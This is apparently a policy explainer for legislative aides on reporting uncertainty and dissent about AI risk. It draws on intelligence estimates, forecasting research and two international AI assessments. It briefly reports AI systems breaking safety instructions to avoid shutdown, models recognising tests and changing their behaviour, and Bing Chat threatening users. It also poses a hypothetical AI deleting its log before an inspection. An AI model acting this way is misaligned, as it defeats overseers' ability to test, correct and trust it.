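The directive prohibits analysts from shaping their work to favor a policy, but it also tells them not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. The Congressional Research Service's instruction to be "neutral" conflated not favoring a policy with avoiding difficult judgments. An analyst can stay neutral on whether to pass a kill-switch bill and still judge whether the evidence shows that AI systems can escape.

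The rules are weaker in practice. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that the directive never defined its confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used the seven-step scale. The analyst wants four steps, because colleagues spent meetings debating whether something was "likely" or "very likely."

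### Three meanings of "likely"

British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). They prefer words to numbers because most of their judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look too exact. They also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using a standard tool that covers the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. With each rating, they note what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would reduce that uncertainty. An aide who wants a model for confidence ratings would do better to copy the British one.

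The same words have different ranges on the different scales. Kent's are included for comparison.

| Scale | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Lowest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | 55–80% | 20–45% | 1–5% |
| UK yardstick | about 55–75% | about 25–35% | above 0 to about 5% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% | 0–1% |
| Kent | 63–87% | 20–40% | 2–12% |

Suppose an aide's memo on AI and the power grid quotes a US intelligence report, a British one and the climate panel, and each calls an event "likely." The member will assume the three events are about equally probable. But the event in the US report could have a 57% chance, which the climate panel would call "about as likely as not," and the event in the climate report could have a 90% chance, which US analysts would call "very likely." Only probabilities from 66% to 75% count as "likely" for all three organizations. The aide should keep each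 source's wording and print its probability range next to it.

The scales are least useful for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the worried group began with a 25% estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, which all three organizations would call "unlikely." The skeptics' 0.1% is too small for the American scale, which starts at 1%. On the British scale it would be a "remote chance," but so would 4%, which is 40 times as high. For events this rare and severe, an aide should give the number.

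British intelligence already applies its yardstick to AI. In January 2024, the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It didn't say by how much, so even a tiny increase would make this 95% claim true. In May 2025, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses failed to keep up. On the yardstick, that phrase means 40% to just under 50%, but it sounds much like the one that confused Kent's board, and an American reader could easily take it to mean 10%. Unlike most public forecasts about AI, the 2025 judgment states its main assumption.

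### How an estimate records dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a security question. Members of Congress can request one. A senior officer manages the drafting, then specialists from each agency review the text together and try to agree on it. An agency that can't persuade the others may record its disagreement in the text. In Kent's day, the director of central intelligence had the final say on the findings, but agency heads could put their own views in the footnotes.

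Readers can therefore see who disagrees, about which sentence, and why. Agencies can also agree on a claim but differ in their confidence. In a 2017 assessment, a related kind of joint report, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, four senators asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but analysts finished this one in under three weeks, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). They took much of the text from older papers, met for one day to coordinate it and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman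 of the council that produced the estimate later told the committee that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus."

The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts of the US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq that the White House released in 2003. The first paragraph stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." It also said that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, and referred readers to a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau at the end of the key judgments.

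That dissent is a good model. The bureau first accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to stay able to build them. It then said that the evidence didn't add up to a "compelling case" for a full program. Much of the case rested on aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The bureau cited Energy Department experts who found the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges, and it argued that they were probably for artillery rockets. Its reasons included the large number of tubes, how the Iraqis had tested them, and how little they had done to hide the purchases.

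The placement of the dissents was less good. The Energy Department's was in parentheses right after the claim about the tubes, where it was easy to see, but the State Department's came several pages after the sentence it disputed. The State Department's view that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in an annex near the back.

Inspectors found no revived nuclear program after the invasion, so the State Department's doubts were justified. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, which the estimate had listed under "high confidence." Recording dissent could not have warned lawmakers about that error, because no agency had dissented. The Senate committee concluded that most of the major key judgments were either overstated or not supported by the intelligence. One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was developing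 a drone for biological attacks but didn't join the Air Force's footnote against it, and thought the rush to produce the estimate was probably the reason. The committee, though, doubted that more time would have fixed the basic errors.

Goldman's warning against counting heads applies to agencies too, because "most agencies" also made the dispute look less close than it was. Four agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but two of them intercept communications and collect images rather than weigh all the evidence. The agencies that do weigh all the evidence split two to two, and one of the dissenters, the Energy Department, employed the government's nuclear experts.

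### What the public version left out

Three days after the agencies approved the estimate, and a week before the vote, the CIA published an unclassified paper with nearly the same key judgments. This was the version most people could read. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. The public paper left out "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, and so presented opinions as facts. It also left out the box of confidence levels, so readers didn't learn that analysts had low confidence that they could tell whether Saddam would attack the United States or give weapons to al-Qaeda. It changed "most agencies" to "most analysts" and didn't name the agencies that dissented.

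The public paper also added the words "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the list of ways Iraq could deliver biological weapons. Not all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. For example, the paper omitted a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

The cuts misled the public, but the officials involved gave the Senate committee ordinary reasons for them. One had told the drafter to avoid "we" because the paper might come out without a named author, and readers wouldn't know who "we" was. He called the change purely stylistic. Others said their council never revealed disagreements between agencies in public papers, because Iraq could learn which cover story for the tubes Americans would believe. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured the analysts to change their judgments.

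Senators could read the classified version, but few seem to have done so. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* found 22 who said they had read all 92 pages before voting, while the offices of 38 others said they hadn't or couldn't recall. The Washington Post had earlier put the number at six. No reliable record exists. Many senators relied on summaries and briefings, so a dissent has to be in the shortest version of a document to have much effect.

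### What rounding costs

Analysts often defend vague words by arguing that world politics is too complicated for exact odds. Friedman and colleagues tested this argument on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, the tournament's 1,832 volunteers made forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

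They graded each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a range, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and scored it again.

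| Forecasts rounded into | Average rise in error, everyone | Average rise, superforecasters | Median rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three ranges, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two ranges, like "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Most people's estimates lose very little information when expressed in the directive's seven ranges. They lose much more when expressed with "we judge," which means only that something is more likely than not. Putting "we judge" back in the public paper on Iraq would therefore have shown readers that the claims were uncertain, but not how uncertain.

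The figures for superforecasters look enormous partly because their errors were already tiny. A superforecaster who gives a 98% chance to an event that happens scores 0.0004. If forecasts are rounded to three ranges, 98% becomes 83.3% and the score rises to 0.028, which is 70 times worse but still good.

Rounding matters more for rare disasters. The skeptics' 0.1% estimate would become 3%, the midpoint of the directive's lowest range. In the earlier example of a $500 million program that pays off if the risk is above 0.5%, rounding alone would change their advice from no to yes. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters lost the most accuracy when their most extreme estimates were rounded, and most of the 2023 skeptics were superforecasters. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many people are overconfident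 near 0% and 100%.

The test can't show whether anyone can tell a 2% risk by 2050 from a 3% risk, because forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. It also assumes that readers interpret each word correctly, which the climate experiments make doubtful. In real briefings, words probably lose more information than these figures suggest.

Numerical probabilities also have drawbacks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But those who had to produce numbers became more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. This is a reason to prefer numbers from practiced forecasters and to be wary of an aide's own estimates.

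### Testing a checklist for rival explanations

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence, marks whether each piece fits each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to keep analysts from looking only for support for their first idea.

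*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique and used it on a probability task with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent and slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

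In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed.

The results may be weak partly because the technique ignores how likely each explanation was at the start. Dhami and colleagues note that this can lead it away from the correct answer. Suppose an AI system deletes its activity log. Based on past cases, an investigator thinks there is a 95% chance that the cause is a bug and a 5% chance that it is a cover-up. The system deleted the log just before an inspection, which would happen in 30% of bugs and 90% of cover-ups. The only evidence counts against a bug, so the technique favors a cover-up. But the chance of a cover-up is 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 14%.

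These were artificial tasks with known answers, and the technique might still help people think of explanations they would have missed. An aide could use it to list explanations, but shouldn't use it to choose among them. Checking that an expert's probabilities add up to 100% takes less time.

### What an AI briefing can borrow

The most useful thing to borrow is the form of the State Department's dissent, with the placement of the Energy Department's. The aide names the dissenter next to the claim, then gives what the dissenter accepts, what they reject and why. On the claim that future AI could escape human control, the entry might read:

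Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims. But they expect other safeguards to work even where alignment fails, so they don't conclude that advanced AI will escape control. The AI Futures Project expects those safeguards to break down once AI surpasses humans.

A member can ask more about a dissent attributed to a named source than about "some experts disagree." The aide should compare the final page with the draft before it goes out, because whoever cuts a memo from four pages to one is likely to cut names and qualifiers first.

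Intelligence analysts often have to protect their sources, so readers must trust a description of someone they can't identify. This part of the system mostly doesn't transfer, because an aide can usually name the source and let the member check. The main exception is a company's private test results, where the directive's questions about access and motive are useful. The aide should report who ran the tests, when, and what the company withheld.

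An estimate also has a fixed list of agencies whose chiefs must approve it, so an agency's silence roughly means that it agrees. AI has no such list, and an expert's silence usually means only that nobody asked for their view. An aide who finds no dissent should therefore list the experts the office asked. Critics outside the companies may also lack the access they would need to object, which the State Department's analysts had because they worked inside the government.

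Long-term AI forecasts also lack fast feedback. The tournament's forecasters found out within months whether they were right and could learn from it, but nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2050 in time to help this Congress. An office can still record the short-term forecasts that experts give it, such as whether a model will break into a defended test network by next June, and calculate their Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

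## How two international AI assessments report disagreement

Two groups of scientists have recently tried to assess AI the way the climate panel assesses global warming. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, published its *Preliminary Report*. Neither report uses a defined scale for likelihood or confidence, and neither includes a named dissent, so readers have to judge from ordinary prose how much the experts disagree. Lawmakers may well take either report as the view of the world's experts.

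### Who writes and who decides

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the Safety Report, and the UK government commissioned it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the UN panel, which had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Assembly later appointed the panel's members, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported.

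| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Authors | Over 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio | The members, led by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Review | Outside specialists, then the nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups | Members plan to consult other scientists next |
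| Last word | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible | The panel |
| Time | About a year from planning to publication | About a month and a half of writing |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers of the Safety Report, which covers their models. The writers decided which of the companies' comments to use.

Bengio leads both groups, and two other UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two groups therefore counts for more than one opinion but much less than two, by Goldman's test for counting experts.

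Neither group is allowed to recommend policies, but the UN panel comes close. It calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive," yet its members write that agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, "demands action." They also call a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems the most urgent change needed in governance. Both statements depend on costs and values as well as evidence, but a lawmaker who knows that the panel makes no recommendations may read them as scientific findings. Bengio's team mostly describes the tradeoffs, for example that restricting biological AI tools could hold back medical research.

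### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They report that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly." Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think it implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

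The writers trace this dispute to disagreements over what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy it. This breakdown is useful to lawmakers because tests can provide evidence about AI's abilities and laws can affect its deployment.

But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view. The writers cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but citation counts don't measure how common a view is among experts. "Some" could mean a handful of people or half the field. Each view gets about a sentence, which could suggest an even split.

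The UN panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it. It describes no dispute about this. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel says the risk is growing but not how large it is, so a reader can't tell whether it is growing from 0.01% or from 10%. Under the climate panel's rules, authors who know only the direction of a change may state their confidence but not a likelihood.

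They also write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study could accept that and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%.

### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report the dispute over biological weapons in more detail because researchers have run experiments on it. These "uplift studies" compare how well people do a task with AI's help and with the internet alone. One recent study found that AI helped substantially. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but their samples were small and they tested older models. Laws and treaties also limit research on real weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

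In another study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures. Some experts reply that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials. The writers conclude that it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. They also mention a study of novices, funded by an industry group, that had not yet reported results. An aide can tell a member all of this, including which result to wait for.

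The UN panel lists the subject among its evidence gaps. It writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The first claim is firmer than the Safety Report, which called the evidence of real-world help mixed. Newer studies might justify the firmer wording, but the panel cites none for it.

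The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so its silence on governments' weapons programs doesn't mean its members think the danger is small.

### Progress to 2030

For the Safety Report, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, developed four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI still needs close human checking, much as it did in 2025. If it slows, AI is a useful assistant. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For example, airliners stopped getting faster after 1960, and DNA sequencing sped up dramatically after 2000.

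Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. This is honest, and it discourages a government from planning for only one future. But they don't put a number on "plausible", so a reader could easily take four boxes of similar length to mean four equal chances, even though they also say that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

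The Forecasting Research Institute supplied some numbers on narrower questions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years of progress in two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Unlike in the passage on loss of control, readers can see what each group believes and how far apart they are.

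The UN panel's section on "possible" trajectories describes only one path. Larger models and early agents come first, then networks of agents and robots, and in the long term, self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration." The panel mentions shortages of energy and data but gives no dates or probabilities. At the launch, Bengio said that uncertainty about the future was a point the report "really hammers," according to a United Nations transcript. He told reporters that companies' progress could stall next month or the exponential trend could continue, a range of outcomes that the trajectories section does not convey.

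The panel reports disagreement better on economics. It says forecasts of AI's effect "span an order of magnitude." The conservative estimates it cites put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces) below 1% over ten years. Others put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

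According to a footnote, most of the disagreement in one large survey remained when experts assumed the same speed of AI progress, because they differed over how labor markets would adapt. But Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they picture AI's future differently. The explanation a lawmaker accepts would determine whether they look for better evidence on jobs or better forecasts of AI.

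Some of the panel's economic figures also need checking. The text gives 1.2% a year as the survey's median estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth by 2030, but the footnote describes the same figure as productivity growth in general, which would include gains unrelated to AI.

### What "balanced" and "broad consensus" mean

The UN panel defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism." This definition sensibly doesn't promise each side equal space, the usual cause of false balance. But the panel doesn't explain how to tell when bias is "undue." The definition also covers only empirical data, so it gives little guidance on extinction or superintelligence, where people lack data and argue from theory.

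The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also states that its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This lets its 40 members publish quickly, since one objection can't block the text. But readers can't tell which points any member rejected, or whether all 40 members or only 25 support a given sentence.

Ressa described the text differently at the launch, as "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." But if members need not endorse every point, some sentences may go beyond that minimum. Calling the text a floor also assumes that negotiation removed only alarming claims, when members may have removed reassuring ones too.

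The Safety Report has a similar problem. Its contributors hold sharply different views. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, and both argue that AI is a "normal" technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction from AI, were also senior advisers. The report carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual's view. An aide therefore can't cite Narayanan as supporting the passage on loss of control, or learn from the report what he would have changed.

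In its dissent on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau said which claim it rejected and why. Either AI group could have printed something similar. Some members of an international panel might not want to contradict their own governments by name, but the report could protect them by giving a count instead of names, such as "Six of the 40 members think this overstates the risk, because the evidence comes only from laboratory tests."

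### From the full text to the press release

Few lawmakers will read the full Safety Report, and the shorter versions leave out most of the content of its passage on loss of control.

| Version | What a reader learns about loss of control |
|---|---|
| Full section | Experts disagree greatly; some think extinction plausible; current systems lack the necessary abilities; the dispute turns on abilities, behavior and deployment |
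| Executive summary | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving; some can tell when they are being tested |
| One-page list of key developments | Safety testing has become harder because models can recognize tests |
| Press release | Some models can recognize tests and change their behavior |

The executive summary drops both the possibility of extinction and the experts' disagreement about it. It keeps the dispute among economists over jobs, so space alone doesn't explain the cut. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), doesn't mention loss of control.

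The release is also firmer on other subjects. The full report says AI has a success rate of about 80% on software tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. The release says AI can complete some tasks that would take "multiple hours," but gives no success rate. Both could be true, since AI can sometimes finish longer tasks, but only the full report lets a reader judge how reliable it is. On biological weapons, the release repeats that companies couldn't rule out that their AI could help novices, but leaves out the doubt about whether novices could overcome the practical obstacles.

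It also describes "over 100 independent experts" as the authors. The report lists a writing team of just over 30, and the larger number includes people who only advised. An aide who writes that "100 experts concluded" something would repeat this mistake.

The UN's press release and news coverage stated the UN panel's message more strongly than the panel had. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes." In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks to "our species" were too high. The panel also wrote that, if the current rate of improvement continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. UN News' *‘The science is here’* repeated the prediction without that condition.

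### How fast the reports went out of date

Bengio's team used evidence published before December 2025. They projected that, if the trend held, AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. In May 2026, three months after the report was published, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours at the same success rate.

The mathematics forecast held up no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark, by 2030. The UN panel reported in July that the best score on FrontierMath had already reached 88%. The two figures may cover different problems, but the panel's figure covers three tiers of difficulty, so its test is unlikely to be the easier one.

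The UN panel's figures ran only through May. Its evidence that AI systems evade control came largely from laboratories, and the Hugging Face breach happened the month the panel published. The UK institute's Zero Energy results followed in December.

An aide can still use both reports to explain how a risk might arise and what evidence is missing, because those explanations go out of date more slowly than test scores. But a quotation like "current systems lack the capabilities" needs the date it was written. In a memo from December 2026, "current" would wrongly suggest that someone had checked the latest models.

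### Should AI have its own IPCC?

The UN panel already resembles the climate panel in some ways. Governments appoint its members, and it will publish regularly, with its first comprehensive report due in 2027 and shorter briefs in between. The main difference is that governments don't approve its text.

Supporters of a fuller version can argue that line-by-line approval would make the findings harder for governments to dismiss, as it does for climate science. A permanent body could also serve countries that have no experts who can test advanced models, and it could try to build the scientific consensus that Bommasani finds missing.

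The strongest objection is speed. Parts of the Safety Report were out of date within three months, and the climate panel, the IPCC, needs far longer than that to produce a report. Another objection is political bargaining. Bengio said at the launch that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. The UN therefore leaves policy to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments negotiate.

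An AFP reporter raised the opposite concern. She said the IPCC also mostly described and explained the science thirty years ago, and "it didn't work." Many of its experts have since told governments what to do. Bengio answered that scientists can still argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. That keeps the report itself neutral, though readers who know the co-chairs' public positions may not separate those positions from the report.

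An IPCC-style body also depends on published research, but AI companies hold much of the important evidence. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should shape AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. On that view, a new panel would achieve little unless governments also gave independent researchers better access to the models.

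Slow government approval is a poor fit for AI, but adopting the climate panel's scales would take little extra time. The UN panel's members could also poll themselves before they start drafting. Each could privately estimate, for example, the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the panel could publish all 40 answers without names. The answers would show only what these 40 people think, and the Assembly didn't choose them for their forecasting skill. But lawmakers could see whether "broad consensus" covers estimates from 1% to 3% or from 0.1% to 25%.

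## How a disputed claim comes to sound settled

A phrase like "broad consensus" can hide a dispute even when nobody means it to. Overconfidence, or stating a claim for or against a risk more firmly than the evidence allows, often builds up in small steps. An expert gives too narrow a range, a summary leaves out a condition, and a speaker picks the estimates that suit the speech. Both "AI will probably kill us all" and "there's no evidence of danger" can reach a lawmaker this way.

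### Experts who are too sure

Over about 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" never happened. The experts most in demand tended to be more overconfident, so an aide who finds experts through news stories may start with the wrong ones.

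Ranges have the same problem. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked American finance executives for a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. Across more than 13,300 answers over ten years, the actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time.

Those executives could check their answers within a year and still didn't learn to widen their ranges. People who forecast AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so an aide has little reason to expect better ranges from them. If a researcher puts a risk at 5% to 15%, the memo should read "she estimates 5% to 15%," because "the risk is between 5% and 15%" presents her opinion as a measurement.

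### From the paper to the speech

Researchers tend to state their main result more cautiously in the body of a paper than in the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly authors claimed their main result in different sections of articles from eight journals. In six journals, the claims were least confident in the discussion section. In the humanities and social science journals, confidence differed little between sections. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, so the pattern may not hold everywhere, but an aide who reads only abstracts probably sees findings stated more confidently than they are in the full papers.

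News reports don't always make findings sound more certain. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compares 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news, and the news versions were less certain. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), using 1.1 million pairs, reports the same for findings in abstracts, but also that journalists overstated findings from limitations sections. The claim that the press exaggerates science is therefore too strong. The findings most at risk of overstatement are those the researchers themselves had doubts about.

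Repetition can also make an estimate sound like a fact. Thousands of documents say that irrigated farming grows 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced both figures through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as sources for the figures contained original data, and 60% to 80% of the citation trails ended in a document that had no data or didn't contain the figure. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from the available data, they got 18% to 50% for crops and 45% to 90% for water.

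They also found that writers had turned an uncertain claim into a firm one, such as "40–45%" into "40%," in 9% of the citation trails, and had done the reverse in about 8%. In medicine, the errors have been more one-sided. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how surgeons who removed cancers that had spread to the lungs mostly cited each other, while an article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations in the network.

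A figure about AI could easily go the same way. The MIT panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities covered losses of more than $100 billion as well as mass deaths, and the panel assumed that nobody took new measures. An aide short of space might write, "Experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe by 2030." A speechwriter who has only that memo might write, "Experts say there's a one-in-five chance that AI will kill millions of us by 2030." Both changes are natural, but the panel never estimated what the speechwriter claims.

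### "Even the floor is 10%"

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is a printout for people about to meet a lawmaker or an aide about AI. Its suggested reply to "experts disagree" is that they disagree about how large the risk is (10% to 50%) and how soon it will arrive, but not about whether it exists. It adds, "Even the floor is 10%," and suggests comparing AI to an airplane with a 10% chance of crashing.

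The printout lists material from the campaign group ControlAI and from Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The list doesn't show that either group wrote the line, so an aide who quotes the line should attribute it only to the printout.

The 10% to 50% range resembles the estimates of prominent people who worry about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger at more than 10%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25%. Anyone who heard only these four could honestly believe that 10% was the lowest estimate.

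Other experts give much lower probabilities. The median skeptic's estimate in the 2023 forecasting study was near 0.1%, even though that figure covers some permanent collapses as well as extinction. In the 2022 tournament, three-quarters of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% or less, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 25% of respondents gave a 0% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 48% gave at least 10%. A campaigner could say that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk, and an industry lobbyist could say that a quarter see none. Each would be omitting the other's figure and the fact that only about 17% of the researchers contacted had replied.

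The campaigner's comparison to flying doesn't depend on the false claim that the floor is 10%. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day worldwide, so a 0.1% chance of crashing would mean about 100 crashes daily, and people would refuse to fly at that rate too. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a passenger can usually wait for a safer plane with little trouble, while halting AI development would be expensive. A lawmaker who accepts "the floor is 10%" and later hears about the skeptics may also stop trusting the accurate parts of the pitch.

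*But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a better answer. It accepts that experts disagree and argues that the disagreement shows the field is immature, not that things are fine. A skeptic can dispute that argument but can't point to a factual error in it.

The printout also describes ControlAI's lessons as coming from more than 140 "congressional briefings." The lawmakers in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* are members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how quickly details change in a summary, even of a friendly source.

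### When "no evidence" means nobody looked

Overconfidence can also make a risk seem smaller than it is. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed a state AI safety bill, arguing partly that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That phrase could mean researchers had searched hard and found little, or that few had searched.

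A lawmaker could hear that there is "no evidence" a model has some dangerous ability whether a good test found nothing, a poor test found nothing, or nobody ran a test. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. If testers don't find it with a test that would catch it 90% of the time, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If the test would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. If nobody ran a test, it stays at 10%. Some models can also recognize a test and change their behavior, which makes a clean result weaker evidence.

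*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. It first discusses what companies disclose, noting that Microsoft published no report on the cause after it fixed Bing Chat, which had threatened some users in 2023. The harms that are easiest to measure also get the most study, and disasters without precedent leave no records. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth. A shuttle with a 10% chance of failure on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so nine safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

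They also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel interests did later. A 2024 article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. That is a fair reason to read the article carefully, though it doesn't show that the article is wrong.

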